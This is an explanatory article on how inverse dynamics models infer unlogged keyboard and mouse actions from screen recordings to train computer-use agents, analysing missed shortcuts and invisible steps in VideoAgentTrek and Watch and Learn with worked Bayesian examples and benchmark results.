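# Unobserved actions in screen recordings used to train computer-use agents

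## What a screen recording leaves out

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Developers can train one on recordings of people working at a computer, and two decades of software tutorials, coding livestreams, film-editing sessions and game playthroughs have left plenty of these online. However, a video of a spreadsheet lesson shows the teacher's screen but seldom includes a record of which keys the teacher pressed or when they pressed the mouse button. An agent has to learn to produce these actions.

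Developers therefore use another model to infer the missing actions from changes on the screen. If a "K" appears in a text box, someone very probably pressed the K key. This works for much computer work, but not all of it. Copying a line of text changes nothing visible. A macro can make forty characters appear with a single keystroke. When someone types a code they read on their phone, the recording doesn't show where the code came from. These are *invisible steps*, meaning things the demonstrator (the person at the recorded computer) did or consulted that the frames do not show at the time.

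### From video to training data

The basic training method is behavior cloning. Developers take recordings that pair each moment with the action that followed, and train a model to give high probability to the demonstrator's next action. The trained model's rule for choosing its next action is called its policy. The actions can come from an input log, the operating system's timestamped record of key presses, clicks and mouse movements. But a log exists only if somebody turned it on before the work began, so nearly all screen recordings on the web lack one.

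The usual way around this has three stages.

1. A small group of people record their screens with an input log running. On these recordings developers train an inverse dynamics model (IDM), a model that infers which action took place from the frames around it.
2. The IDM goes through a much larger collection of recordings that have no logs and assigns actions to moments in them. These are the inferred labels.
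3. Behavior cloning trains the policy on the large collection, with the inferred labels standing in for the demonstrators' real actions.

The third stage doesn't check the labels, so if the IDM misses a key press, the policy trains as if the key press never happened.

*Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) tested an early version of the idea on small simulated tasks. The method let an agent act at random and trained an IDM on each state, the action taken and the next state. It then used the IDM to fill in the most likely action between each pair of states in demonstrations that contained only states, and ran behavior cloning on the completed record. Learning the IDM took 1,000 random steps for balancing a pole on a cart and 500,000 for making a simulated four-legged "ant" run. The policies did about as well as those from methods that had the demonstrator's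 actions, except on a task of driving a car up a hill, where they did worse. These tasks were easier than a desktop because the IDM received the simulator's own state variables instead of a screen image that could leave information out.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI applied the recipe to real video on a large scale in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, using the game Minecraft. Contractors played for $20 an hour on a modified copy of the game that saved a picture and the player's inputs twenty times a second. The team used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an IDM. On recordings held back from training, it reached 90.6% accuracy on key presses and accounted for 97% of the variance in mouse movement. The IDM then labeled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web. The team estimated that logging that many hours directly would have cost millions of dollars. The policy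 cloned from these labels could chop down trees and build a crafting table. After more cloning on videos of early play, and then training by trial and error, it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, which no earlier agent had done.

Later papers, including *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025), apply the same method to ordinary software. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes an agent trained on 11 million hours of screen recordings.

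The two models in the recipe have the same output, an action, and differ in what they get to work from. Write a_t for the action at time t and o_1, o_2 and so on for the frames, with o_T the last frame of the clip. Then the IDM is

p(a_t | o_1, …, o_T), that is, p(a_t | frames before and after t),

and the policy is

π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t), that is, π(a_t | frames up to t).

An inverse dynamics model (IDM) differs from a policy only in which frames it can use. A policy acts live and has only the frames up to the current moment, while an IDM works on a finished recording and can also use later frames. Behavior cloning then picks the policy that minimizes the sum of −log π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t) over the recording, with each a_t supplied by the IDM.

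### Why the inference usually works

To predict the next key in a half-written email, a policy has to model, to some extent, what the writer wants to say. The IDM is also given the next frame, which already shows the typed "K". Baker and colleagues found their IDM about a hundred times more data-efficient than a behavior-cloning model trained on the same recordings, and they attributed this to the game's rules being far simpler than its players' behavior.

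Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, split that explanation in two. One part is simplicity. Take a maze in which an expert walks to the exit, and let s be the expert's position before a move and s′ the position after it. Subtract one from the other. If s′ − s is (1, 0), the expert went right; if it is (−1, 0), left. That one subtraction works in every maze of every size, whereas the expert's policy more or less has to memorize the route. The other part is randomness. On an open grid with the goal in the far corner, an expert may go right or down as the mood takes them, so the best possible policy is stuck with something like a coin flip. The IDM still reads the move off the change in position, with certainty. In general

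H(a | s, s′) ≤ H(a | s),

where H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the action. Being told the next state can't, on average, make the action harder to guess.

That inequality guarantees only that the IDM is no more uncertain than the policy, so the IDM can still be uncertain. Morin and colleagues state that their expert never walks into a wall, and the maze trick depends on this. If the expert did walk into a wall, its position would stay the same, s′ − s would be (0, 0), and in a corner a push to the left would look just like a push upward. *Pixels to Keys*, a 2026 NVIDIA paper by Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues on inferring key presses from video games, gives nearly the same case from a driving game, where a car that turns while pressed against a wall hardly shows the turn.

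Many actions in desktop software have no visible effect when they are performed. For example, the screen stays the same when a user presses a shortcut that the active program ignores, copies something, or saves a file again without having changed it.

### Identical frames

No IDM can get past this, however large, and the reason takes two lines. Let A and B be two sequences of actions that lead to exactly the same frames, X. The IDM's only input is X, so it returns the same answer whether A happened or B did. Bayes' rule gives the best answer available:

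P(A | X) / P(B | X) = [P(X | A) × P(A)] / [P(X | B) × P(B)] = P(A) / P(B).

The frames are equally likely under both sequences, so their probabilities cancel, leaving only how common A and B were to begin with. The IDM learns this from what people did in its logged training recordings. If they did A 70% of the time in such situations and B 30%, an IDM that always answers A will be wrong 30% of the time, and more training on the same kind of input won't reduce that error. Different input might, such as a longer stretch of video, more frames per second, the sound of the keyboard, or a log.

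"Identical" here means identical in the frames the model receives, even if the demonstrator's monitor showed a difference. Baker and colleagues shrank each Minecraft frame to 128 by 128 pixels, the smallest size at which they could still make out the game's menus. Lu and colleagues reduced the clips they used to train action detection to four frames a second. Such reductions are reasonable with thousands of hours of video to process, but each one removes details that would have let a person watching the original screen tell some actions apart.

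Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often these omissions matter, because the actions at risk are often rare. Pillai and colleagues trained two IDMs on the driving game Trackmania that differed only in whether the model also received optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel had moved between frames. Both got 92.9% of key states right, but on the key that restarts the car, which a player uses once per attempt, one had an F1 score of 0.50 and the other 0.73. F1 combines precision, the share of inferred actions that are right, with recall, the share of real actions that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. Similarly, if one in two hundred actions at an office computer is a save, an IDM can miss every save and lose only half a percentage point of accuracy.

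However, behavior cloning seems to tolerate bad labels. Baker and colleagues trained several inverse dynamics models on different amounts of logged play, labeled the same videos with each, and compared the resulting policies. With less than ten hours of logged play, the policies crafted nothing. The crafting rate then rose until about a hundred hours and leveled off, so the remaining 1,800-odd hours led to little or no visible improvement in the game.

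Random labeling errors do less harm than systematic ones. If an inverse dynamics model (IDM) occasionally mistakes a left turn for a right turn, the correct labels across thousands of examples outweigh the mistakes. But an invisible step is missed at the same point in the task every time, so there are no correct labels to outweigh the error. Cleaning the data can make this worse. In Minecraft, 35% of human actions were null actions, with no key pressed and no mouse movement. Early policies trained on such data often sat idle more than 95% of the time, so the team deleted the null frames. That was sensible for Minecraft, but in office recordings it would also delete the frame of any copy command that the IDM had mislabeled as "no action".

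### A clerk enters an invoice

An invented example helps distinguish the cases. A clerk has an emailed invoice open in one window and an accounting program in another. The clerk selects the invoice number, copies it with Ctrl+C, switches windows with Alt+Tab, and takes eight seconds to find the right form and paste the number in. The clerk then presses F8 to run a text-expander macro (a small program that replaces a shortcut with stored text), which fills in the supplier's address. The form requires an approval code, so the clerk reads six digits from a text message on a phone, types them, and saves with Ctrl+S.

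| Step | What the frames show | Kind of invisible step |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl+C on the invoice number | No change, until the number appears in the form eight seconds later | Delayed trace |
| Alt+Tab | The accounting program is now in front | Ambiguous cause |
| F8 | A complete address appears at once | One key with many effects |
| Approval code from the phone | Six digits appear one after another | Off-screen context |
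| Ctrl+S | No change, if the program gives no sign of saving | No trace at all |

An IDM can use a *delayed trace* to label an action only if its input includes the later frames where the trace appears. The Minecraft IDM processed 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, at a time. The team kept only the labels for the middle half, because frames near the end have too little future video after them, so each label had between 1.6 and 4.8 seconds of later video behind it. The clerk pastes eight seconds after copying. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* describes an open IDM for desktop recordings that takes ten screenshots at five per second, or two seconds of video. Neither model can infer the Ctrl+C from the paste, although the step is recoverable in principle, and Standard Intelligence uses minutes of video to label a copy from the paste that follows it. A policy trained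 without the copy learns to paste without copying first.

The switch to the accounting program has an *ambiguous cause*. The user may have pressed Alt+Tab or clicked the taskbar, or the program may have come to the front by itself to display a message. The frames provide some evidence, because a click on the taskbar requires the cursor to be there. If the cursor is resting in the middle of the email, the keyboard is the better guess. An IDM may do well here, and confusing Alt+Tab with a taskbar click matters little, since both get the agent to the right window.

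The macro, *one key with many effects*, is an odder case. An IDM can only output the types of action in its action set. When an address appears all at once, it may output forty key presses in a fraction of a second, or a paste. Both are false. Accurate labels are usually the useful ones, but here the false label "type this address" would serve an agent quite well, while the true label, F8, would be useless on any computer without the clerk's macro.

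Ctrl+S leaves no trace on screen if the accounting program has no indicator for unsaved work. Unlike with Ctrl+C, later frames don't reveal it either, unless the program crashes. An IDM may leave the save out, or it may have learned from logged recordings that people tend to save after filling in a form, and insert one whether or not it happened. p(doom) lists among its model's known limitations that it can miss or hallucinate actions that have no visual evidence.

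The approval code poses a different problem. The IDM correctly labels all six key presses, so an audit comparing its labels with a log would find no errors. But the recording lacks *off-screen context*, information that the demonstrator used and that never appears in the frames. The policy has to predict the digits from the frames up to that moment, which don't contain them. Because every invoice has a fresh six-digit code, the policy has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. It will still type six digits, since every demonstration includes them. Or it may copy another number on the screen that happened to match the code in training. This is a form of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on a cue that accompanied the demonstrator's actions without causing them.

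### Who saved the file?

A recording of a clerk using an accounting program may show an "unsaved" mark in the title bar in one frame and no mark in the next, a quarter of a second later. The clerk may have pressed Ctrl+S, or may have opened the File menu and clicked Save so quickly that the menu appeared and disappeared between the two sampled frames. The program may also have saved the file by itself, in which case the correct label is "no action".

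All the numbers in this example are assumptions. Ctrl+S accounts for 50% of saves in this office, the menu for 20% and autosave for 30%. If the cause was Ctrl+S or autosave, the frames are certain to show the mark gone and no menu. If it was the menu, there is a 10% chance, which is a generous estimate, that no frame shows the menu open. The calculation ignores the cursor's position, which would reveal some of the menu clicks. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each cause is its share of saves multiplied by the chance of these frames under that cause, divided by the sum of these products for all three causes, which is 0.82.

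| Cause | Share of saves | Chance of these frames | Product | Probability given the frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl+S | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 61% |
| Menu click between frames | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Autosave | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 37% |

A perfect IDM, one that makes the best possible use of its input, assigns a 61% probability to Ctrl+S. Torabi and colleagues kept the most likely action, so every such moment is labeled Ctrl+S. Out of a hundred of these labels, 61 are right, 37 record a key press that nobody made, and 2 record a click as a key press. Baker and colleagues instead write their training objective with actions drawn at random according to the IDM's probabilities. Fewer individual labels are then right, about 51 in a hundred (0.61² + 0.02² + 0.37²), but the proportions are correct, with Ctrl+S getting 61% of the labels.

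The policy may only need action labels that are in the right proportions. Morin and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, a policy cloned from the probabilities of a perfect IDM matches the expert's own, because averaging p(a | s, s′) over all the states s′ that might follow s gives p(a | s), the frequency with which the expert takes action a in state s. Individual labels can therefore be wrong without harming the policy, as long as the errors balance. This is a strong argument for not worrying about ambiguous causes, and it is valid under its assumptions.

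However, the proof assumes that the unlabeled recordings come from the same expert doing the same task as the logged ones, which Morin and colleagues name as a limitation. In a second office, where autosave accounts for 80% of saves, Ctrl+S for 15% and the menu for 5%, the same frames would indicate Ctrl+S with a probability of only 16% (0.15 out of 0.955). An IDM trained in the first office would still assign it 61%, because nothing in the frames distinguishes the two offices. Web video has the same problem, since it comes from a great many offices. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of models that predict how an environment will change, describes the quality of inferred labels as an under-discussed issue for a related reason: the errors are concentrated at the edges of the training data, where reliable labels are most needed.

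Labeling key presses that never happened usually does less harm than missing real ones. An agent trained on the invented key presses saves more often than it needs to, which does no damage in most programs. If real uses of Ctrl+S are labeled "no action", the agent learns that the unsaved mark goes away if it waits. On a computer with autosave turned off, that agent closes the program and loses the invoice.

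A higher frame rate would solve only part of this problem. At sixty frames a second, the recording would show any menu opening and closing, so the menu click could be removed from the table. That would leave probabilities of 62.5% for Ctrl+S and 37.5% for autosave, which produce identical frames at any frame rate.

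## VideoAgentTrek: key presses missed in tutorial videos

VideoAgentTrek is a system for turning YouTube software tutorials into training data for a computer-use agent. Lu and colleagues, at the University of Hong Kong and Alibaba's Qwen team, released it in October 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The system extracted 1.52 million labeled steps from 39,000 videos without manual annotation. The team also tested its action detector against input logs and published the results for each type of action. Based on those results, the detector found about one in twelve key presses.

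### From tutorial to training step

The team began with searches such as "Excel tutorial" and "How to use Windows". If at least 80% of the videos it sampled from a channel were suitable, it collected all of the channel's videos, then used their tags to find more. This produced about 55,000 videos, or 10,000 hours.

A program called ScreenFilter then removed footage without computer work, such as slides or a presenter facing the camera, which left 7,377 hours. It checks one or two frames per second for a mouse cursor and keeps stretches of at least six seconds in which 80% or more of the frames contain one.

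A two-part inverse dynamics model (IDM) labels the actions. The first part, the event detector, is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters that processes images and text. The team trained it on ten-second clips, at four frames a second, cut from 154 hours of screen video with input logs from the OpenCUA project. The detector takes a clip's 40 frames and lists the events with their types and times, such as a click from 1.5 to 2.0 seconds and typing from 3.5 to 5.5 seconds.

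Delayed traces are hard to use in clips this short. The invoice clerk pastes eight seconds after copying, so both actions fall in the same ten-second clip only if the copy occurs in the clip's first two seconds, which is a one-in-five chance.

For each event, the second part of the IDM works out where the click landed, what text the person typed, or which key they pressed. It can use a higher frame rate, up to 30 frames a second for a half-second click. But it only processes the segments that the detector has found, so it never receives the frames of a key press that the detector missed.

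Finally, GPT-5 writes a first-person rationale for each detected action, as if the demonstrator were thinking aloud. It receives the action and its content, screenshots from before and after, and a transcript of the narration from a minute before to a minute after. The finished training example is a sequence of screenshots, rationales and actions.

VideoAgentTrek's detector lists only the events it finds, so a missed key press has no entry, and the actions before and after it appear consecutive in the record. In the Minecraft work, by contrast, Baker and colleagues' IDM labeled every frame, so a missed press was recorded as "no action" or some other action.

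### Counting the missed presses

Lu and colleagues tested the detector on 23 hours of held-out recordings with 20,282 logged events. The scoring was lenient because a detection counted as correct if it had the right type and overlapped the real event even briefly.

| Action type | Logged events | Detected events | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll | 1,691 | 1,448 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
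| Click | 14,247 | 12,222 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Type | 2,040 | 1,480 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Drag | 1,462 | 971 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Press | 842 | 177 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The detector had a recall of 0.08 on 842 logged key presses and a precision of 40% on the 177 presses it reported. Only 70 or 71 correct detections fit both rounded figures, so it missed 771 or 772 presses. The other 106 or 107 presses it reported matched no logged press. With so few correct detections, the recall figure has some sampling error, but not enough to bring it near the figure for clicks.

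The missed key presses hardly affect the detector's overall scores, which were 0.88 for precision and 0.70 for recall. Key presses made up 4% of the logged events, so finding all of them would have raised overall recall only to about 0.74.

Lu and colleagues attribute the weak keyboard results to subtle visual evidence. This is surely part of the explanation, though some single keys have obvious effects, such as Enter when it submits a form. A shortage of examples may also have contributed. Of the 771,945 events in the training logs, only 2,570 were hotkeys (keyboard shortcuts such as Ctrl+C), or one in 300. Single keys were far more common, at 138,660, but the team merged short consecutive events into longer ones before training, so many of those keys may have become part of a stretch of typing. The test results have no separate row for hotkeys, which probably count as presses, though the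 paper doesn't specify this.

A later model, p(doom)'s IDM for desktop recordings, can output a shortcut such as Cmd+S as a single action. It reached an F1 score of 0.86 on 44 hand-checked clips from Macs, but that score covers all action types, so it could be high even if the model did badly on shortcuts.

The team also checked the second part of the IDM, which infers each action's content. Reviewers judged whether each of 500 predicted actions, taken from tutorials the model had not trained on, would plausibly cause the change on the screen. They accepted 71% of 324 clicks but only 17 of 47 key presses (36%). Multiplying these shares by the detector's recall suggests that roughly 54% of real clicks and 3% of real key presses end up in the data with the right content. These estimates are rough because the two tests used different recordings and the reviewers' sample may have included false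 detections.

Pressing Ctrl+C can produce the same frames as pressing nothing, so no review based on video alone, including this one, can measure how well an IDM handles invisible steps. This review also covered only actions that the system had found. In a separate check of ten tutorials, reviewers estimated that the detector found about 70% of the actions. But they had no logs for these videos and could count only the actions they could see, so the true share is probably lower.

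### How a missing label becomes a skipped step

Suppose that in every demonstration a clerk selects an invoice number, copies it with Ctrl+C and clicks on the accounting program's window. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the detector always finds the selection and the click but finds the copy with probability r. A fraction r of the records then read "select, copy, click" and the rest read "select, click", so the label after "select" is "copy" with frequency r and "click" with frequency 1 − r.

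Let q be the probability that the policy copies after selecting the number. Behavior cloning chooses the q that minimizes

L(q) = −r log q − (1 − r) log(1 − q).

The minimum is where r/q = (1 − r)/(1 − q), so q = r. With r = 0.08, the policy copies 8% of the time, even though the clerk copied every time. In the other 92% of cases, it clicks on the accounting program and pastes whatever is already on the clipboard. Someone may notice the blank field if the clipboard is empty, but if it holds the previous invoice's number, the form looks complete with the wrong number in it.

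More videos of the same kind would leave q at 0.08, but how often the agent copies also depends on how it picks its actions. If it draws them at random according to the policy's probabilities, it copies 8% of the time. If it always takes the most probable action, it never copies, because "click" has a probability of 92%. Always taking the most probable action also makes moderate errors harmless. With a recall of 0.76, the figure for clicks, the agent would perform the step every time. Where only two actions compete, recall has to be above 50% for this to happen, and recall for key presses is far below that.

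The derivation assumes that the policy can tell whether it has already copied. VideoAgentTrek's agent can do this in principle, since its input includes its earlier actions and rationales as well as up to five recent screenshots. An agent that received only the current screenshot would skip half of the copies even with perfect labels, because the screen looks the same before and after the copy, and the same image would be labeled "copy" half the time and "click" the other half.

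The recall of 0.08 is an average over every key press in the test, probably including keys such as Enter and Tab that often change the screen. Recall for a copy that leaves no visible trace may well be close to zero. It may be higher for some copies, because spreadsheet programs such as Excel draw a moving dashed border around copied cells.

The misses are also not random. If the detector found every copy in a spreadsheet and none in an email program, and spreadsheets accounted for 8% of copies, a policy that can tell the two programs apart would always copy in the spreadsheet and never in the email program. Its average would still be 8%, but its chance of copying in any single situation would be either 100% or 0%.

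There is some evidence that the tutorials also differ from the test recordings. "Press" made up 1.1% of the detector's output on the test recordings, whereas the data mined from YouTube contain 145,860 actions of type "key", or 9.4% of the total. The second part of the IDM can change an event's type, so it may have relabelled some "type" events as "key". That would not explain the whole difference, because typing and key presses together make up 23% of the mined actions but only 10% of the detector's output on the test. Tutorial makers may use the keyboard more, or the IDM may make more false detections on their videos. Without input logs for the tutorials, nobody can tell how many of the 145,860 labels are right. The mined data also have no hotkey type, so a copy shortcut could appear only as a "key" action, if at all.

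People also copy with the mouse, and the detector is much better at finding clicks. Suppose demonstrators use a menu for a fifth of their copies, and each menu copy takes a right-click and then a click on "Copy". If the detector finds each click with probability 0.76, independently, it finds both 58% of the time. Out of 100 copies, the labels would include about 6 made with the keyboard and 12 with the mouse. An agent trained on them would copy more often than 8% of the time and would usually use the menu, which works just as well. Missed key presses therefore do the most damage to steps that demonstrators almost always take with the keyboard.

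### Does the cursor filter remove keyboard work?

ScreenFilter requires a visible cursor, so it may discard work done only with the keyboard. Lu and colleagues don't report how much keyboard work was in the roughly 2,600 hours it removed, so what follows is inferred from the filter's rules.

The mouse cursor usually stays on the screen while the user types, so such footage passes the filter. But some programs and operating systems hide the cursor during typing until the mouse moves. A long session in a text editor or command-line window could then fail the 80% requirement. The filter can also miss visible cursors. It found 88.5% of the cursors in a test set of images.

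ScreenFilter is less likely to discard a single shortcut in the middle of mouse work. The clerk selects the invoice number with the mouse, so the cursor is on the screen around the time of the copy, and the filter allows short gaps. The filter therefore probably reduces the amount of sustained keyboard work in the data, while the detector probably causes most of the missing copies. Running ScreenFilter on recordings that have input logs would show which key presses it discards.

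### Rationales written around a gap

The rationales could make a missing step harder to notice. This is also an inference, because Lu and colleagues don't report testing it or comparing their agent with one trained without rationales.

When the detector misses the clerk's copy action, GPT-5 receives a click on the accounting program, screenshots from before and after it, and perhaps narration about copying the number across. GPT-5 is prompted to write four to eight sentences on what "I" am trying to do and why now, and to avoid hedging. The required output has fields for a description of the action and for the thought, but none for reporting that a step seems to be missing.

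The model is likely to write a rationale such as "The number is selected, so I'll switch to the accounting program and enter it," which makes the incomplete sequence read as a sensible plan. The prompt increases this likelihood because it tells the model to treat speech as a weak hint and to go by the screenshots if the two conflict.

Alternatively, the model may infer from the narration that the number was copied and write "I've copied the number, so now I'll switch windows." This rationale correctly describes what the demonstrator did, but the action that follows it is still only a click. A policy trained on many such examples would learn to write that it had copied the number without copying it. Because its earlier rationales become part of its input, it would continue as if the number were on the clipboard.

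A rationale that mentions copying may still help, because it at least preserves the demonstrator's intention, and later training on accurate recordings could connect that intention with the real shortcut. But the narration might be more useful earlier, when actions are being detected. Tutorial makers often name the keys they press, but the detector uses only the video, and the transcript is added after the actions have been identified.

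### What the trained agent gained

Lu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 26 billion tokens (the small units into which models divide text and images), nearly all from the mined tutorials, and then on another 8 billion tokens of clean human demonstrations. They chose this order because they expected errors in the mined data. The second stage can teach keyboard steps that the first one missed, at least in the kinds of task that the clean demonstrations cover, so the 8% is not a prediction for the finished agent.

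The main test was OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, in which an agent attempts 369 tasks on a live desktop and a script checks the results. The original model succeeded on 4.5% of the tasks. Trained on clean demonstrations alone, it reached 9.3%, whether it had 20 or 50 steps per task. With the video stage first, it averaged 14.1% over three runs with 20 steps and reached 15.8% in a single run with 50. In the 50-step runs, the video stage raised the number of completed tasks from 33 to 57.

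The mined data helped a good deal despite the missing key presses. Clicks make up two thirds of the mined actions, and the IDM labels them fairly well. But the gains were uneven. The agent with video training solved six of the 15 email tasks in its 50-step run, compared with two without video training. It solved only one of the 46 spreadsheet tasks, the same as without video training. On the 92 tasks that span several programs, where copying matters most, the number solved rose from four to eight. These differences are consistent with weak keyboard skills, but a 7-billion-parameter model can fail at a spreadsheet for many other reasons.

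The second test, AgentNetBench, uses 100 recorded tasks and checks whether the agent's next action matches one the benchmark accepts. Video training raised the share of correct steps from 64.1% to 69.3%. Lu and colleagues break these results down by action type.

| Action | Clean demonstrations only | Video, then clean demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 67.1% | 76.7% |
| Enter text | 71.9% | 73.3% |
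| Keyboard shortcut | 48.4% | 56.2% |
| Single key press | Not reported | 44.1% |
| Drag | 14.5% | 26.4% |
| End the task | 58.8% | 23.7% |

The score for shortcuts rose by almost eight points, which is evidence against the idea that the video stage taught the agent to avoid them. The agent may have learned the shortcuts from the clean demonstrations and improved because it better understood what was on the screen. But this test penalizes skipped steps only lightly. If the agent leaves out a copy, it loses one point, and the next question starts from a recording in which the human did copy. On a live desktop, the paste would fail, and the task probably would too.

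The mined data contain no action for declaring a task finished, and the agent with video training scored 23.7% on that action, compared with 58.8% for the agent without it (last row). Both agents went through the same clean training, which didn't undo the effect. The agent may have come to use the action less because the video labels lacked it. The tutorials, which average 39 steps, may also have taught it to keep going. Lu and colleagues count this persistence as a benefit, since only the agent with video training made use of the extra steps on OSWorld-Verified.

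None of the live results report keyboard steps separately, and neither benchmark separates out the invisible ones. A direct test would be to train the same model twice on fully logged recordings, once with every event and once without the key presses that the detector misses. The difference in performance between the two agents would show how much the missing labels hurt.

### OSWorld-Verified since 2025

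Agents now score much higher on this benchmark than VideoAgentTrek's 15.8%. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% working only through the screen, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results. An agent from the company Intelligence Indeed that could also run code scored 90.2%. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, lists 86.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. People completed about 72% of the tasks in the original OSWorld.

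Small models have also advanced. On Yutori's list, the 7-billion-parameter OpenCUA-7B scored 28.2% in July 2025, three months before VideoAgentTrek appeared, and EvoCUA-8B reached 46.1% in January 2026. VideoAgentTrek's scores measure what mined video added to one weak model, but we can't infer much from them about how well current agents use a keyboard. The leaderboard doesn't list training data, so we can't tell from it whether the leading agents learned from inferred labels.

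OSWorld 2.0, a harder test, has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to the research group Epoch AI. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 as completing 41.7% of the tasks in full, in a run with modified tasks and grading.

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to locate agents' errors. A test that checks only the final result can't show whether an agent failed because it skipped a copy step or because it clicked in the wrong place. Dong argues that keyboard errors need a different remedy from imprecise clicks. Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld and 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro.

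## Watch and Learn: a set of action labels with no keyboard shortcuts

Watch and Learn, a system from Google and Ohio State University, has no label for key presses, while VideoAgentTrek's detector has one but misses most of them. Watch and Learn's inverse dynamics model must label every action in a tutorial as a click, release, scroll, type, wait or move. When a demonstrator presses Ctrl+S, the label is either "wait" or another action the demonstrator didn't take.

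Song and colleagues released Watch and Learn in 2025 and presented it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. They labeled 53,125 YouTube tutorials for 69 applications, including Microsoft Office, Photoshop and the Linux terminal. Agents completed more tasks after training on these labels, so data without shortcuts can still be useful. But the actions missing from the set cause particular errors.

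### Two frames, one action

The IDM takes two consecutive frames and outputs one action. It adds a screen position for a click or a move, and the text for typing. "Click" here means pressing the mouse button, and "release" means letting go. A fixed program then combines a click and a release into an ordinary mouse click, and a click, a move and a release into a drag.

The training data came from a program that browsed the web by itself. It opened pages from a March 2025 crawl, performed up to 15 actions per session and saved a screenshot before and after each one. Forty-eight copies running in parallel collected about 600,000 of these transitions in three and a half days. About 45% of the actions were clicks, 20% scrolls, 15% mouse movements, 10% releases, 8% typing and 2% waits. When typing, the program entered a word from a list of about 5,000 common English words, and it never pressed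 a keyboard shortcut.

The program also discarded any transition in which fewer than 50 pixels changed, unless the action was a wait. This is sensible, because a click that changes nothing looks like a wait. But it means that every pair of frames with no visible change in the IDM's training data was labeled "wait".

Watch and Learn samples one frame per second when filtering out unusable tutorial footage, but it gives no rate for the frame pairs that the IDM labels. The rate matters because each pair gets only one label. At one frame per second, if a clerk copies a number and switches windows within the same second, the two actions get one label. At ten frames per second, a word typed over two seconds is spread across 20 pairs, although the IDM learned typing from pairs in which a whole word appears. Whatever the frame rate, two frames are too few to connect a copy with a paste eight seconds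 later.

### What happens to the clerk's shortcuts

The table shows how this system would likely label the clerk's invoice example. The labels are inferred from the action set and the training data, and are not outputs of the IDM.

| What the clerk did | What changed between the frames | Likely label | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl+C | Nothing | Wait | To pause after selecting the number |
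| Alt+Tab | The accounting program fills the screen | Click at some position | To click there |
| Ctrl+V | The invoice number appears | Type the number | To type the number |
| F8 macro | The address appears | Type the address | To type the address |
| Ctrl+S | Nothing, or a small mark disappears | Wait | To pause once the form is complete |

If the accounting program gives no sign of saving, the system will almost certainly label the save as a "wait". An "unsaved" mark in the title bar may not help much. The system resizes each frame to about 704 by 704 pixels, so an asterisk eight pixels wide on a 1,920-pixel-wide monitor shrinks to about three pixels. When actions look alike, Song and colleagues also choose the shortest sequence that fits the frames as the label. This avoids inventing actions, but it produces the same error each time.

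Alt+Tab is more likely to become a click. Suppose that 30% of the clicks in the training data replaced most of the page, as links do, and that 5% of the waits did so because a page finished loading. Leaving the other four actions aside, the probability that a sudden change of the whole screen came from a click is

(0.45 × 0.30) / (0.45 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.05) = 0.135 / 0.136,

or about 99%. The IDM must then give the click a position. It learned positions from web pages, where the program often clicked on or near links and buttons, so it may well choose a link in the clerk's email.

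An agent trained on that label clicks on the link. The accounting program stays in the background, and a web page or an attachment may open. Unlike the failure in VideoAgentTrek, where the agent skips the step and goes on, a substituted label makes the agent do something else, which can have its own effects. Replaying the inferred actions from the same starting state would expose this error, because the click wouldn't bring up the accounting program.

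Some substitutions are harmless or even useful. Labeling the paste as typing gives the agent a way to fill in the form without the clipboard, by reading the invoice number in the email and typing it. The missing copy then doesn't matter, as long as the agent can still see or remember the number. This works well for a short number, but not for an image, a folder of files or 300 rows of a spreadsheet. The IDM also has to read the number correctly from the frames, even though it was trained on common English words.

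Song and colleagues name the lack of shortcuts as a limitation but argue that it matters little, because most shortcuts have an equivalent in a menu or toolbar. An agent that never presses Ctrl+S can indeed still open the File menu and click Save. However, the recording of the clerk contains no menu, and the IDM labels only what is in the recording, so at that point in the task the agent gets an example of waiting, not of opening a menu. It has to learn to use the menu from other tutorials, in which the demonstrator used the mouse. There are probably plenty of these, since a teacher who wants viewers to follow along has a reason to use the menus.

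The argument is weakest for command-line work. Programming tutorials make up 24% of the videos, and the system utilities include PowerShell and the Linux terminal. In a terminal, Enter runs a command, the up arrow brings back the previous one and Ctrl+C stops a running program. Usually no on-screen button does the same thing. Song and colleagues found smaller gains in applications that need a lot of text entry, rare actions or fine control. This is consistent with missing shortcuts limiting the gains, but it doesn't single them out as the cause.

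### A test without shortcuts

Song and colleagues tested the IDM on 100 transitions for each type of action. It got both the type and the details, such as the position of a click, right in 91.7% of them. This is a good result, but the test doesn't measure how the IDM handles shortcuts, because the correct answer for every transition is one of the six labels.

Let s be the share of real actions in a tutorial that are shortcuts. The IDM gets all of these wrong. If it does as well on the other actions as it did in the test, its accuracy on the tutorial is

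(1 − s) × 91.7%.

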